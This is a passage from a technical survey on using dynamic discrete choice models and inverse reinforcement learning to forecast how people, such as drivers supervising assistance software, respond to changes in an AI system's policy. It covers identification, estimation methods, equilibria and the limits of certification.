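| 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.928 | −0.458 | 71.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.562 | −0.825 | 65.5% |

Most empirical studies assume an annual discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, according to Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*. They note that several recent studies have estimated values below 0.9, and that such impatience can significantly change the predicted effects of a policy. The convention is little help with driving, because an annual factor of 0.95 is almost exactly 1 per minute, whereas a driver deciding whether to glance at a phone may hardly think beyond the next bend.

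Analysts can learn how much people value the future from situations that differ in their future consequences but not in their present payoffs. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, call the assumption that two present payoffs are equal an *exclusion restriction*. One of their examples is American insurance for prescription drugs. Patients paid 25% of the cost until their total spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after reaching the threshold, while a forward-looking patient nearing it late in the year cuts back earlier. Similarly, a countdown to when driver-assistance software hands back control would make the driver's awareness more valuable without making the phone any less interesting now.

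Abbring and Daljord proved that one such restriction generally leaves a finite number of possible discount factors, apart from values very close to 1, but may leave more than one. Applied researchers had often assumed that it leaves only one. In the paper's numerical example with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same data. This can happen because an impatient person facing large differences in future payoffs can respond as strongly as a patient person facing small ones.

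The number of candidate discount factors depends on how long today's choice continues to have an effect. If taking the reference action ρ times in a row removes that effect, at most ρ candidates remain. Under the old software, a single minute of looking away leaves every driver out of touch, so a valid restriction of this kind would leave at most one. Hao and colleagues show that further candidates can be eliminated by weaker assumptions about the shape of the payoffs, such as that they rise with some variable or do so at a decreasing rate.

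Beliefs create another ambiguity. Suppose that drivers of the old software wrongly believe that they stay aware half the time when they look away. Payoffs for watching of 0.974 when aware and −0.412 when out of touch, with looking away again at zero, then reproduce the 80% and the 50%. The new software would make this belief true, so these drivers would keep the same watching rates in each state and watch 76.5% of the time overall. Their choice records would look the same as those of well-informed drivers who enjoy watching a little less.

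Magnac and Thesmar avoid this problem by assuming that beliefs are correct. People do not see the consequences of actions they never take, but in this model they can learn about those consequences by observing others in the same situation who chose differently. Users of a new AI system may have few such people to observe.

People also make mistakes, and different combinations of preferences and errors can produce the same choices. A driver who always picks the worst option under the negated enjoyment payoffs behaves exactly like one who always picks the best option under the original payoffs. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this argument about inverse reinforcement learning in 2018, and added that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Milder errors, such as those from habit or inattention, are more plausible, and the analyst has to bring in assumptions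 about them from outside the choice data. If those assumptions are wrong, the estimated payoffs will be wrong too, even when the model fits the choices perfectly.

### Predictions that do not depend on the missing payoffs

Suppose the developer keeps the old software and gives drivers a reward worth 0.5 for each minute they watch. With the enjoyment payoffs, the value D of starting a minute aware now solves

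D = log(1 + exp(1.062 + 0.9·D)) − log(1 + exp(−0.325 + 0.9·D))

The solution is D = 1.09. Drivers watch in 88.5% of the minutes they begin aware and 65.9% of those they begin out of touch, which comes to 85.2% of all minutes. With the worry payoffs, D is exactly 1 higher and the payoffs of watching relative to looking away are exactly 0.9 lower. Since the model multiplies D by 0.9, the two differences cancel, and the forecast is again 85.2%.

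They do not cancel for the new software. With the worry payoffs, the equation is

D = 1 + log(1 + exp(−0.338 + 0.45·D)) − log(1 + exp(−1.725 + 0.45·D))

and the solution is D = 1.588. Drivers now watch 59.3% of the time when aware and 26.7% when out of touch, so that

W = (0.593 + 0.267) / (2 + 0.267 − 0.593) = 0.860/1.674

or 51.4%. The enjoyment payoffs gave 65.5%.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing a person who always takes one action with a person who always takes the other. Suppose the driver starts out aware and there are no shocks. With the enjoyment payoffs, always watching is worth 0.562 a minute forever, or 5.62 in present value at a discount factor of 0.9, and always looking away is worth 0. With the worry payoffs, always watching is worth −3.38 and always looking away is worth −9, so the difference is again 5.62. The records identify this difference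 but not either value.

The reward adds 5 to the value of always watching in both cases, so both accounts still lead to the same prediction. The new software changes the value of always looking away, but only with the worry payoffs. There, the driver now avoids the unpleasant state half the time, so the value rises from −9 to −4.5. With the enjoyment payoffs it stays at 0, because being out of touch never bothered the driver. Predicting the response to the warnings therefore requires knowing how unpleasant it is to be out of touch, which the old records do not contain.

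Kalouptsidi and colleagues turned this reasoning into a test. A change in policy replaces the payoffs r_a with H_a·r_a + g_a, where H_a is a matrix that rescales or mixes them and g_a is a list of amounts specified in advance. It may also replace the transition probabilities, which turns M_a into a new matrix M̃_a. If the change to each action's payoffs involves only that action, the resulting behaviour is identified exactly when

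H_a · M_a = M̃_a · H_J

for every action a other than J. The test needs only the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a description of the change. The main cases are these:

- **Adding amounts specified in advance.** H is the identity matrix and M does not change, so the condition always holds.
- **Removing an option.** The prediction is identified if the transition probabilities of the remaining options stay the same. If the removal also eliminates some states, it depends on where people in those states end up.
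- **Multiplying payoffs by a percentage.** The factor has to be the same for every action in a given state. If it differs between states, the transition probabilities must also satisfy conditions that rarely hold.
- **Changing the transition probabilities.** The condition becomes M_a = M̃_a. For the driver, the first row of the matrix is (0.1, 0.9) under the old software and (0.55, 0.45) under the new, so the condition fails.
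- **Adding an option.** Its payoffs must be a weighted mixture of existing payoffs, plus known amounts, and its transition probabilities must be a matching mixture.

Other economists had already established the results for added amounts and changed transition probabilities. Kalouptsidi and colleagues contributed the general condition and the cases between those two. They also showed that added amounts and a common rescaling of all payoffs are essentially the only payoff changes that pass the test for any transition probabilities.

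A specification may cover people's welfare as well as their behaviour. Predicting changes in welfare requires a further condition, which some changes don't meet even though their effect on behaviour is identified. For added amounts, the effects on both behaviour and welfare are identified.

### An entry subsidy and a fertiliser tax

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how much the distinction can matter by simulating a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. The firm pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 in each period when it is already established, and receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. Real data on such costs are rare, so researchers usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Both restricted models reproduce the firm's behaviour exactly. But with the scrap value at zero, the estimated entry cost is −0.5, as if the firm were paid to enter.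 With the fixed cost at zero, the estimated entry cost is 113.5 and the scrap value is 120.

The table gives the probability that an inactive firm enters when demand is low. Without a subsidy it is 73.0%.

| Subsidy | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 off the entry cost | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| 10% off the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

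The two subsidies are the same in reality, because 10% of 9 is 0.9. A researcher who described the subsidy as a percentage would have to know the entry cost, which the choice data do not identify. With the scrap value set to zero, the percentage subsidy becomes a tax in the model, because the estimated entry cost has the wrong sign.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues' second application uses real data on American farmland from several hundred counties between 2008 and 2013. Landowners decide each year whether to plant crops. The usual restriction sets the payoff of not planting, apart from observed returns, to zero however long the land has been out of crops. They compared estimates under this restriction with estimates that did not need it, which used land resale prices to measure what a field is worth to its owner. They tested the restriction and rejected it.

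They then made two predictions with each model. The first, the long-run response of cropland to a lasting change in crop returns, is identified, and both models gave an elasticity of 0.57. The second, the effect of a rise in replanting costs designed to resemble a fertiliser tax, is not identified. The model with the restriction predicted 32% more cropland, and the model with land prices predicted 16% less.

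The restricted model was wrong about the tax because it estimated a negative benefit from leaving land fallow. Its estimated cost of planting was $722 an acre on land that had crops the year before and $2,584 after a year without them. When the estimation also used land prices, these costs were $1,229 and $1,119, which is more plausible because a year of rest restores nutrients. The tax was meant to remove part of the benefit of fallow, so in the restricted model it worked as a subsidy.

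The data could support the crop-return prediction because the model also assumed that payoffs split into two parts, one that depends on observed returns through a single coefficient and one that depends on the action and the field's history. If returns vary enough, the data identify the coefficient but not the other part. A change that affects only observed returns then works like adding a known amount to payoffs, so its effect is identified.

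The same assumption also makes it possible to predict responses to some changes in transition probabilities. The variable whose movements change must enter only the identified part, and people's own choices must not affect how it moves. In the simulated firm, all versions of the model gave the same predictions for a different pattern of demand. Their predictions would not generally match if the firm's own actions had new consequences. These results hold only if the assumed form of the payoffs is correct.

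### Sorting changes to an AI policy

A developer can use the test to sort planned changes before estimating anything. The right-hand column applies when the discount factor, the shock distribution and people's beliefs are known.

| Change to the AI policy | Change in the model | Is the response identified? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, fee or delay with a known payoff | Added amount | Yes |
| Blocking an option, such as typing while driving | Removed action | Yes, if the other options lead where they did before |
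| A new pattern of prices or waiting times that users cannot influence | Changed movement of an outside variable | Yes, if the assumed form of the payoffs is correct |
| Making a task a certain percentage easier | Rescaled payoffs | Generally no |
| Warnings, reminders or corrections that change what a user's action leads to | Changed transition probabilities | Generally no |
| A new option, such as handing over control | Added action | Only if it is a mixture of existing options |
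| Release to users with different tastes | Payoffs of one group replaced by another's | Only in special cases |

The table is discouraging for many AI systems, because warnings, reminders and corrections work by changing what happens after a person acts. Simple changes of this kind can be harder to predict than large rewards. Suppose the developer replaces the warnings with a display that halves the payoff of watching when out of touch, assuming that this payoff is the effort of catching up. The enjoyment payoffs predict 68.9% watching and the worry payoffs 63.8%. The display reduces watching in both cases, because drivers have less reason to stay aware when catching up is easier, but the size of the reduction depends on the payoff it halves.

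The predicted effect of a known reward still depends on its units and on the discount factor. The 0.5 in the example is in the model's own units, which are multiples of the scale of the shocks. To predict the effect of offering a dollar, a developer has to know how many units a dollar is worth, and that requires records in which money varied. In the farmland study, one unit corresponded to $734 an acre. If drivers cared only about the present minute, the reward of 0.5 would raise watching to 82.5%, compared with 85.2% at a discount factor of 0.9.

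An update often combines several changes, and the condition has to hold for all of them together. If the new software were introduced together with the reward of 0.5, its warnings would still change the transition probabilities, so the combined forecast would not be identified.

### Narrowing the range of forecasts

**Several environments.** The most direct remedy is to observe people under more than one AI policy. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing the same agent in two environments identifies the payoffs, up to a constant, if the transition probabilities differ enough. Suppose the developer runs a trial with a weaker version, whose warnings keep a driver aware only 25% of the time. Once drivers have learned this, the enjoyment payoffs predict that they will watch 67.8% of the time, and the worry payoffs predict 59.8%. The trial would show which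 prediction is closer, and the developer could use those payoffs to forecast the effect of the full version.

The trial exposes some drivers to software whose effects nobody can yet predict, and they need time to learn what it does. The method also assumes policy invariance, meaning that the payoffs are the same in both environments. If the weaker warnings change how unpleasant it feels to be out of touch, the analyst will attribute the change in behaviour to the wrong payoffs.

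**Restrictions from outside the data.** An analyst can assume that two payoffs are equal, or that one is larger than another. This requires no new experiment, but the assumption may be false, and the analyst may choose it for convenience. Abbring and Daljord show that data can sometimes refute such restrictions. If looking away always has a payoff of 0, watching cannot have the same payoff in both states, because the records imply a gap of 1.386 between those payoffs at every discount factor (see the earlier table). But the records cannot refute the assumption that looking away has a payoff of 0.

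**Outside measurements of payoffs.** Land prices provided such a measurement for farmers, and Myrto Kalouptsidi had earlier used the prices of new and demolished ships to measure entry costs and scrap values in shipping. The scrap values varied dramatically with market conditions, although researchers usually set them to zero. Using outside measurements requires further assumptions. The farmland study had to assume that a field's resale price equals its value to the owner, which would hold in a market with many similar buyers. For drivers, the developer would have to measure how unpleasant it is to be out of touch with traffic, perhaps by offering different rewards for putting up with it in a simulator, and then assume that people feel the same on real roads.

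**Reporting the whole range.** If none of this is possible, the analyst can report the *identified set*, all the parameter values or predictions that fit the data equally well. In 2020, Kalouptsidi, Souza-Rodrigues, Yuichi Kitamura and Lucas Lima developed this approach for counterfactuals, with statistical procedures that allow for limited samples. Timothy Christensen and Benjamin Connault have studied how much counterfactuals can change when the assumed distribution of the shocks is only approximately right. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2026 paper by Lars van der Laan and colleagues also finds that some counterfactuals are identified when the payoffs are only partly identified.

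In the driver example, fix the payoff of looking away when aware at 0 and let y, its payoff when out of touch, vary. The forecast for the new software rises steadily with y:

| Assumption about y | Forecast share of minutes watching |
|---|---|
| y is between −1 and 0 | 51.4% to 65.5% |
| y is at most 0 | At most 65.5% |
| No assumption | Can be above 75% |

If we assume that looking away is no more pleasant for a driver who has lost track of the traffic than for one who is aware of it, we can conclude that the software will miss the 75% requirement, but not by how much. To reach 75%, the utility of looking away would have to be at least 0.78 higher for the driver who has lost track, and a developer who wanted to defend the software would need evidence of that difference.

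These ranges still assume a discount factor of 0.9 and correct beliefs. The conclusion that the software fails holds for any discount factor above about 0.15, as long as y is at most 0. It does not hold for drivers who ignore the next minute completely, or for those who already believed looking away was half as risky as it was. If the developer cannot rule out either group, the identified set includes 76.5%, and a verifier that received the whole set could not tell from these records alone whether the software passes.

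## Estimating the model and computing the human response

The forecasts in the driver example came from an equation with one unknown and assumed choice percentages. A developer with real users has limited records and perhaps millions of possible situations. The analyst first uses behaviour under the old AI policy to estimate the users' payoffs, then solves their decision problem again for each new AI policy the developer is considering. Several shortcuts that reduce the computation needed for estimation do not work for forecasting.

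### Solving the problem for every trial parameter

John Rust's *nested fixed point* algorithm puts one loop inside another.

1. Choose trial values for the payoff weights.
2. Solve the Bellman equation for those values.
3. Use the logit formula to work out how probable the recorded choices would be. This probability is the *likelihood*.
4. Change the trial values in the direction that raises the likelihood, and repeat until it stops rising.

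In the driver example, the search might start with payoffs for watching of 0.5 when aware and −0.5 when out of touch. Solving the driver's problem with these payoffs gives watching rates of 74.5% and 51.8%. The recorded rates are 80% and 50%, so the search adjusts the payoffs, ending at 0.562 and −0.825.

Rust introduced the method in 1987 with a study of bus engines. Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace each bus's engine. Replacing an engine meant paying for a new one now, but waiting raised running costs and the risk of breakdown. Rust described each bus by its mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 intervals, and searched for the replacement cost and running costs that made Zurcher's decisions most probable. From these costs he could calculate how many engines the company would buy at other prices.

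Step 2 takes most of the computation. The simplest way to solve the Bellman equation is repeated substitution, which Rawat and Rust say takes about |A|·|S|² operations a round for |A| actions and |S| states. The bus problem needs only about 16,200 operations a round. But each round only multiplies the error by the discount factor, and Rust used a monthly factor of 0.9999, so cutting the error to a thousandth of its size takes about 69,000 rounds, compared with 66 at the driver's discount factor of 0.9.

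*Policy iteration* avoids most of these rounds. It takes a decision rule, solves a system of linear equations for the value of following that rule forever, improves the rule, and repeats. A few steps are usually enough, but each takes about |S|³ operations, or 729,000 for the buses. In 2012 Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd proposed searching over parameters and values together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint, and reported that this was much faster than the nested method. Rawat and Rust attribute the difference to the slow repeated substitution in the version of the nested method that Su and Judd tested. When the nested method uses policy iteration, the two methods take roughly equal time.

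The nested method makes full use of the data if the model is right, but it becomes impractical when there are too many states. It also needs the transition probabilities, and Kang points out that errors in estimating them carry into the solution.

### Reading values off observed choices

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found in 1993 that the analyst can skip the repeated solutions, because the records already show how people behave when they solve the problem. In the driver example, the rearranged logit formula that recovered the payoffs earlier also gives D directly. Under the old software, looking away has the same value in both states, so only the logarithms of its probabilities remain:

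D = log(0.5) − log(0.2) = 0.916

This matches the earlier solution of 0.917, up to rounding, and there was no equation to solve.

In larger models, the analyst estimates the choice probabilities and transition probabilities directly from the records. If the payoff is a weighted sum of K known amounts, the analyst then calculates how much of each amount a person can expect to accumulate after each action, and how much the shocks will add. This requires solving K + 1 systems of linear equations, each only once. The analyst then estimates the weights with an ordinary logit regression.

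The method is unreliable when some choices are rare. Suppose aware drivers look away in only 1% of minutes, and the developer has records of aware drivers for 200 minutes. The expected number of glances away is two. If the records contain only one, the estimate of D rises by log 2, or 0.69, which is most of D's value in the running example. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced this problem by using the first estimates to recalculate the choice probabilities and then estimating again. If the estimates converge as these two steps are repeated, they match those from the nested method applied to the choice data, usually after fewer solution steps.

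Kang objects that the Hotz–Miller method needs an enormous amount of data to estimate the transition probabilities, meaning how each combination of variables leads to the next, when there are many continuous variables, such as speed, distance to the next car and time since the last glance. The nested method requires too much computation in the same situation.

### Learning from recorded transitions

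Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt avoid estimating transition probabilities by using *temporal-difference learning*, a method from machine learning. The analyst approximates the value of a situation with a formula that has adjustable coefficients. For each recorded step, the method compares the value predicted for the current situation with the payoff received plus the discounted value predicted for the next situation, then adjusts the coefficients to narrow the gap.

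This can go badly wrong, as Kang shows with an example. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both states are worth 0. Suppose the formula gives state 1 a value of θ and state 2 a value of 2θ, the discount factor is 0.99, and θ starts at 1. In state 1 the formula predicts 1, but the discounted value of the next state is 1.98, so the method raises θ. In state 2 the formula predicts 2 and the discounted value of the next state is 1.98, so the method lowers θ slightly. If 99% of the records come from state 1, the increases outweigh the decreases and θ grows without limit, even though θ = 0 gives the correct values. This happens because the records cover the states in different proportions from the process whose value the method is calculating, as is normal when an analyst works from old data.

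Adusumilli and Eckardt's other estimator, *approximate value iteration*, holds the previous value estimate fixed while fitting the next one, so each step is an ordinary regression. The estimates converge if a stability condition holds, which the analyst has to check separately. They converge to the true values only if the chosen family of formulas contains them.

Neural versions have a further difficulty because the outcome of an action is partly random. The squared gap between prediction and outcome includes both the value function's error and this randomness, so minimising it favours value functions that vary too little. GLADIUS, an estimator by Kang and colleagues, trains one network for the value of each action and another for the average value of what follows, and uses the second to subtract the random part. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training steps plus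 one over the number of records. This guarantee assumes that the networks can represent the true functions, that the analyst knows the payoff of one action in every state, and that the networks meet a technical condition. Kang gives conditions under which very wide networks meet this last requirement. The method recovers payoffs only for situations and actions that occur in the records.

| Method | What the analyst needs | Main cost | How it fails |
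|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | Transition probabilities; a payoff formula with few weights | A full solution for every trial | Too many states |
| Hotz–Miller | Transition probabilities; plenty of records for each choice | Linear systems, solved once | Noisy frequencies; poor transition estimates |
| Linear temporal-difference | Recorded transitions; a set of basis functions | Low | Can diverge |
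| Approximate value iteration | Recorded transitions | A series of regressions | Can diverge or settle on wrong values |
| GLADIUS | Recorded transitions; one known payoff in each state | Training two networks | No guarantee if the networks cannot represent the truth |

Barnes and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world application of the method. The preferences reflect trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on them improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24%. A safety proof, however, depends on how travellers would respond to a recommender that worked differently, and the improvement in route quality is not evidence about that.

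A method can imitate people well and still be useless for that purpose. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's GAIL trains a system until a classifier cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. Rawat and Rust warn that the reward it learns depends on the transition probabilities during training. Justin Fu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with a simulated four-legged ant. When they disabled two of its legs, the ant trained with GAIL failed completely. Their method separates payoffs from the effects of the environment, and with it the ant learned to crawl. But the proof that this separation works assumes that payoffs do not depend on the action and that outcomes are not random. The driver example violates both assumptions under the new software.

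Flexible machine-learning estimates also tend to come without reliable margins of error. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, derive valid confidence intervals for some counterfactual quantities, including how well a person would do after losing some options and choosing afresh among the rest. They treat the discount factor as known and assume that people take every action with at least some minimum probability. Part of their approach uses the log-probability payoffs described earlier, which rank decision rules correctly as long as the transition probabilities stay the same, so that part can't be used for the driver's new software, which changes those probabilities.

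### A fresh solution for every AI policy

The Hotz–Miller shortcut relies on choice probabilities estimated from observed behavior, and nobody's behavior has been observed under an AI policy that does not exist yet. The analyst must therefore solve the Bellman equation for each candidate policy. A developer comparing 200 candidate policies, with 50 sets of payoffs that fit the past data equally well, must solve it 10,000 times.

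Suppose each problem describes the driver's situation by five variables, such as speed, traffic density, road type, fatigue and time since the last glance, with 20 levels each. That makes 3.2 million states. With two actions, one round of repeated substitution takes about 20 trillion operations, and one step of policy iteration takes about 33 quintillion. Both counts are lower if most states can lead to only a few others, but each extra 20-level variable still multiplies the number of states by 20.

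Better algorithms cannot remove this growth in general. Chee-Seng Chow and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that for problems with d_s continuous state variables and d_c continuous choice variables, the worst-case number of operations needed to find the values to within ε grows at least as fast as

(1 / ((1 − β)·ε))^(2·d_s + d_c)

With three state variables and one choice variable, halving the tolerated error multiplies this bound by 2⁷, or 128. The bound holds for every possible algorithm, but it describes the hardest problems of each size. Rawat and Rust note that it may not apply to problems with special structure, including those in which people choose among a few separate actions.

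In practice analysts approximate the values, often with a neural network, and check the result afterwards. Put the approximate values W into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and compare the outcome, Γ(W), with W itself. The difference is the *Bellman residual*. If V is the exact solution, then V = Γ(V), and the largest error satisfies

max|V − W| ≤ max|Γ(V) − Γ(W)| + max|Γ(W) − W| ≤ β·max|V − W| + largest residual

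Moving the β term to the left gives

max|V − W| ≤ largest residual / (1 − β)

For the driver, with β = 0.9 and a largest residual of 0.001, the bound leads to a margin for behaviour in four steps.

1. Each value is wrong by at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01.
2. D is the difference between two values, so it is wrong by at most 0.02.
3. Under the new software, the gap between watching and looking away contains 0.45·D, so it is wrong by at most 0.009.
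4. The logit formula changes by at most a quarter of any change in the gap, so each choice probability is wrong by at most 0.00225, or about 0.0023.

Computational error in the forecast that drivers watch 65.5% of the time is at most 0.3 percentage points, but uncertainty about the payoffs moved the forecast by 14 points.

The bound holds however the analyst found W, so it gives a reliable error margin even for a solution from an unreliable method. But it requires the largest residual over all states, while training usually minimises an average over sampled ones. The average can be 0.001 while the residual is 0.1 in one state out of a hundred. The same four steps then allow an error of more than 20 percentage points in a choice probability. A discount factor near 1 also weakens the bound. At Rust's 0.9999, a residual of 0.001 allows the values to be off by 10.

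The bound is often much too pessimistic. The driver's choice depends only on D, so adding the same amount to every value changes no decision. In the example, residuals of up to 0.001 can shift D by only about 0.0024, about an eighth of what step 2 allows. Rawat and Rust cite work by Nguyen, who got more accurate decision rules by first subtracting the error at one fixed state, so that the method fits the differences between values rather than their overall level.

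### When people and the AI system respond to each other

So far, one driver has faced software that behaves the same way whatever drivers do. But many AI systems adjust to their users, and users affect one another. The analyst then needs an *equilibrium*, in which each person's decision rule is best given how the AI system and everyone else behave, and the AI system follows its own rule given how people behave. Analysts usually look for one by guessing how people behave, working out how the AI system responds, solving each person's decision problem, and repeating these steps with the resulting behaviour until it stops changing.

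For a single person, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution always finds it. A model of many people may have several equilibria or none, and repeated substitution may not find one that exists. Suppose the developer ships an adaptive version that reads hazards aloud only while the fleet's drivers watch the road less than 68% of the time on average. No single driver can noticeably change that average, so each takes the software's behaviour as given.

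| Drivers expect | They watch | The software then | Expectation correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 71.4% | Stays silent | Yes |
| Warnings | 65.5% | Reads hazards aloud | Yes |

Both rows are equilibria of the same software with the same drivers, but only the upper one meets a specification requiring 70% watching. An analyst who starts the search from last year's 71.4% will find the upper equilibrium immediately and may miss the lower one. If a run of long holiday journeys pushed the average below 68% for long enough that drivers got used to the warnings, the fleet could move to the lower equilibrium and stay there.

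The opposite rule, which warns only fleets that watch *more* than 68% of the time, has no equilibrium in which the software always warns or never warns. Drivers who expect no warnings watch 71.4% of the time, which triggers warnings. Once they expect warnings, they watch only 65.5% of the time, which stops the warnings, so the repeated procedure would alternate between the two figures forever. An equilibrium exists only if the software can warn some of the time, just often enough that drivers who look away are aware in about 23% of cases, which keeps watching at 68%.

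Finding an equilibrium can also be hard even when one is known to exist. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that computing a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, is as hard as a large class of fixed-point problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to games with only two players. Checking a safety claim is harder still, because the claim has to hold in every equilibrium that might occur. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that even deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium giving the players at least a certain payoff is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. These are worst-case results, and games with enough structure, including the driver example, can be easy to solve.

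The developer can remove part of the difficulty by committing in advance to how the software behaves, whatever the fleet does. Each driver then faces an ordinary decision problem with one solution (71.4% watching with silent software, or 65.5% with warnings). Without a commitment, the developer has a reason to switch the warnings on whenever attention falls, because a driver who has already looked away is safer with them. Drivers who foresee this will watch less. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the same problem for governments in 1977. In their example, a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, but people build there because they know it will build dams to protect the houses once they exist.

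Drivers are aware at the start of 71.4% of minutes with silent software and 82.8% with the warnings, so a developer who cares about awareness might prefer to commit to speaking. Either commitment makes the forecast easier to compute. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that linear programming can quickly find the best strategy to commit to in a two-player game, but the problem becomes hard with more players or with uncertainty about what the other player wants.

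The developer also has to keep the commitment in practice. If it retrains the system every month on its users' latest behaviour, the AI policy responds to people even though each monthly version is fixed. Publishing the retraining rule would tell people what to expect, but the policy and people's behaviour would still depend on each other, just as announcing the 68% threshold does not remove the second equilibrium.

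### Forecasts from estimated games

Economists face the same problem when they forecast how competing firms will respond to a new law. In the standard example, two firms are each deciding whether to enter a market where one firm would profit but two would lose money. This game has two equilibria, each with one firm in and the other out. The payoffs don't determine which firm enters, so a forecast also needs an *equilibrium selection rule*, an account of how the firms end up in one equilibrium or the other.

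*A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2026) shows that the analyst can sometimes forecast a policy's effect without estimating or solving the game. The policy must change only a variable that all players observe and that affects their payoffs, and must move it to a value already in the data. Players who faced that value have already adjusted to it, so the observed relationship between the variable and behaviour gives the same forecast as the equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the selection rule must also stay the same wherever the policy leaves the set of possible equilibrium actions unchanged. This exception to the Lucas critique does not cover policies that change who the players are or what they can do.

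They checked the approach against the Wright Amendment, a US law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field until its repeal took effect in 2014. Forecasts based on pre-repeal data did well for Southwest and United Airlines. When a policy moves conditions outside the range of the data, the method gives bounds instead of a single forecast. In simulations, a change in the selection rule could push the true answer outside these bounds, but only slightly when the policy change was small.

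A developer could use this result for a road toll or a published usage fee that already varies between cities. It would not help with the first release of spoken warnings, because no driver in the records has experienced them. It also would not apply to an AI policy that users cannot read, because the result requires that everyone sees what has changed.

When the conditions fail, the analyst has to keep track of every equilibrium. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, combine four kinds of uncertainty:

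- Several equilibria turn a single prediction into a set of possible outcomes.
- Circumstances that the analyst cannot see turn that set into a probability distribution over sets.
- Payoffs that the data do not fully identify produce a whole collection of such distributions.
- Limited data add statistical uncertainty about that collection, which Kline and Tamer express as Bayesian probabilities.

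With unlimited data, the resulting collection contains exactly what the data and the assumptions allow an analyst to conclude. The method also covers changes to payoffs, the number of players and the definition of equilibrium. All the computations for an application to airlines' entry decisions took less than an hour on a mid-range home computer, so the method is usable in practice.

The adaptive software shows how the layers combine. With the enjoyment payoffs, its equilibria are 71.4% and 65.5%. With the worry payoffs, which fit the old records equally well, they are 71.4% and 51.4%. An analyst who cannot rule out either set of payoffs or either equilibrium can guarantee only 51.4%.

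### What Equilibrium World Models certify

Neural networks can compute equilibria in models far too large for a grid, but a small average error can again hide a large error in some states. The standard method trains a network to satisfy the equilibrium equations in the states that its own simulation visits. *Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) calls such solutions self-confirming, because they are accurate on their own typical path and untested elsewhere. A new policy, a crisis or a rare disaster can take the economy off that path, which is when people most want a forecast.

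Their remedy is to train the network on a wider range of states. These include the usual path, states just off it, and states reached by starting from a rare or stressed condition and running the model forward. The model's transition law is known, not learned. A second network approximates expectations about the future to save computing time, but its output does not count as evidence in the final check.

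The tests used economic models of increasing size. In a small growth model with rare disasters, training on a wider range of states cut the equation errors in the disaster region to about a tenth of their previous size. In a larger model of several countries, the new method reached a verified solution from nearly all of the random starting points, while the standard method never reached one.

Another test is relevant to AI policies that change the consequences of people's actions. In a model where spending on protection makes disasters less likely, the method recommended no protection when its estimate of the future depended only on the current state, but it did recommend protection when the estimate also depended on the action. A driver model whose estimate depended only on the state would give drivers no future reason to watch the road, and it would forecast 56.5% watching under the new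 software instead of 65.5%.

Schaab and Scheidegger describe the finished solution as certified. They put the network's decisions into the exact equilibrium equations at states not used in training, and measure how far each equation is from balancing. They state that the certificate doesn't cover states outside the range they chose. This check is much stronger than a low training error, but it differs from a formal proof in several ways.

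| | Certification in Equilibrium World Models | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| States covered | A sample from a chosen range | Every state in the stated range |
| What it establishes | The equations nearly balance at the sampled states | A stated property holds without exception |
| Shocks | A finite set of values standing in for the full distribution | Whatever the formal model contains |
| Other equilibria | Not searched for | Covered if the property is stated for all equilibria |

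Their supporting theorems cover only an idealised family of functions with a mathematical property that neural networks lack. They therefore do not prove that training a neural network reaches the solution, which has to be tested by experiment.

For a single driver, a small residual in every state limits the forecast error, by the bound above. No such bound holds in general for an equilibrium, because the argument relied on a contraction that equilibrium problems need not have. Even a residual of zero does not determine which equilibrium will occur, since both rows for the adaptive software satisfy the equations exactly. The residual also cannot be used to check whether real drivers have the payoffs the analyst assumed.

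## Testing whether the parameters stay fixed when the AI policy changes

To test whether real drivers have payoffs of 0.562 and −0.825, and whether they will keep them once the software starts communicating with them, the analyst has to forecast their behaviour under a new arrangement and then observe what they do. The test has four steps.

1. Estimate the structural model from behaviour under one AI policy.
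2. Forecast behaviour under a different AI policy, and record the forecast before anyone sees the outcome.
3. Make the same forecast with a fitted decision rule.
4. Give people time to adjust, then compare both forecasts with what they do.

The forecast is recorded first because many sets of payoffs fit the old records equally well, and an analyst who knows the outcome can pick a set that reproduces it. It is compared with the fitted rule's forecast because a close forecast is weak evidence for the structural model if plain extrapolation would have come just as close. The trial needs time because a short one would measure drivers while they are still learning, which would favour the fitted rule.

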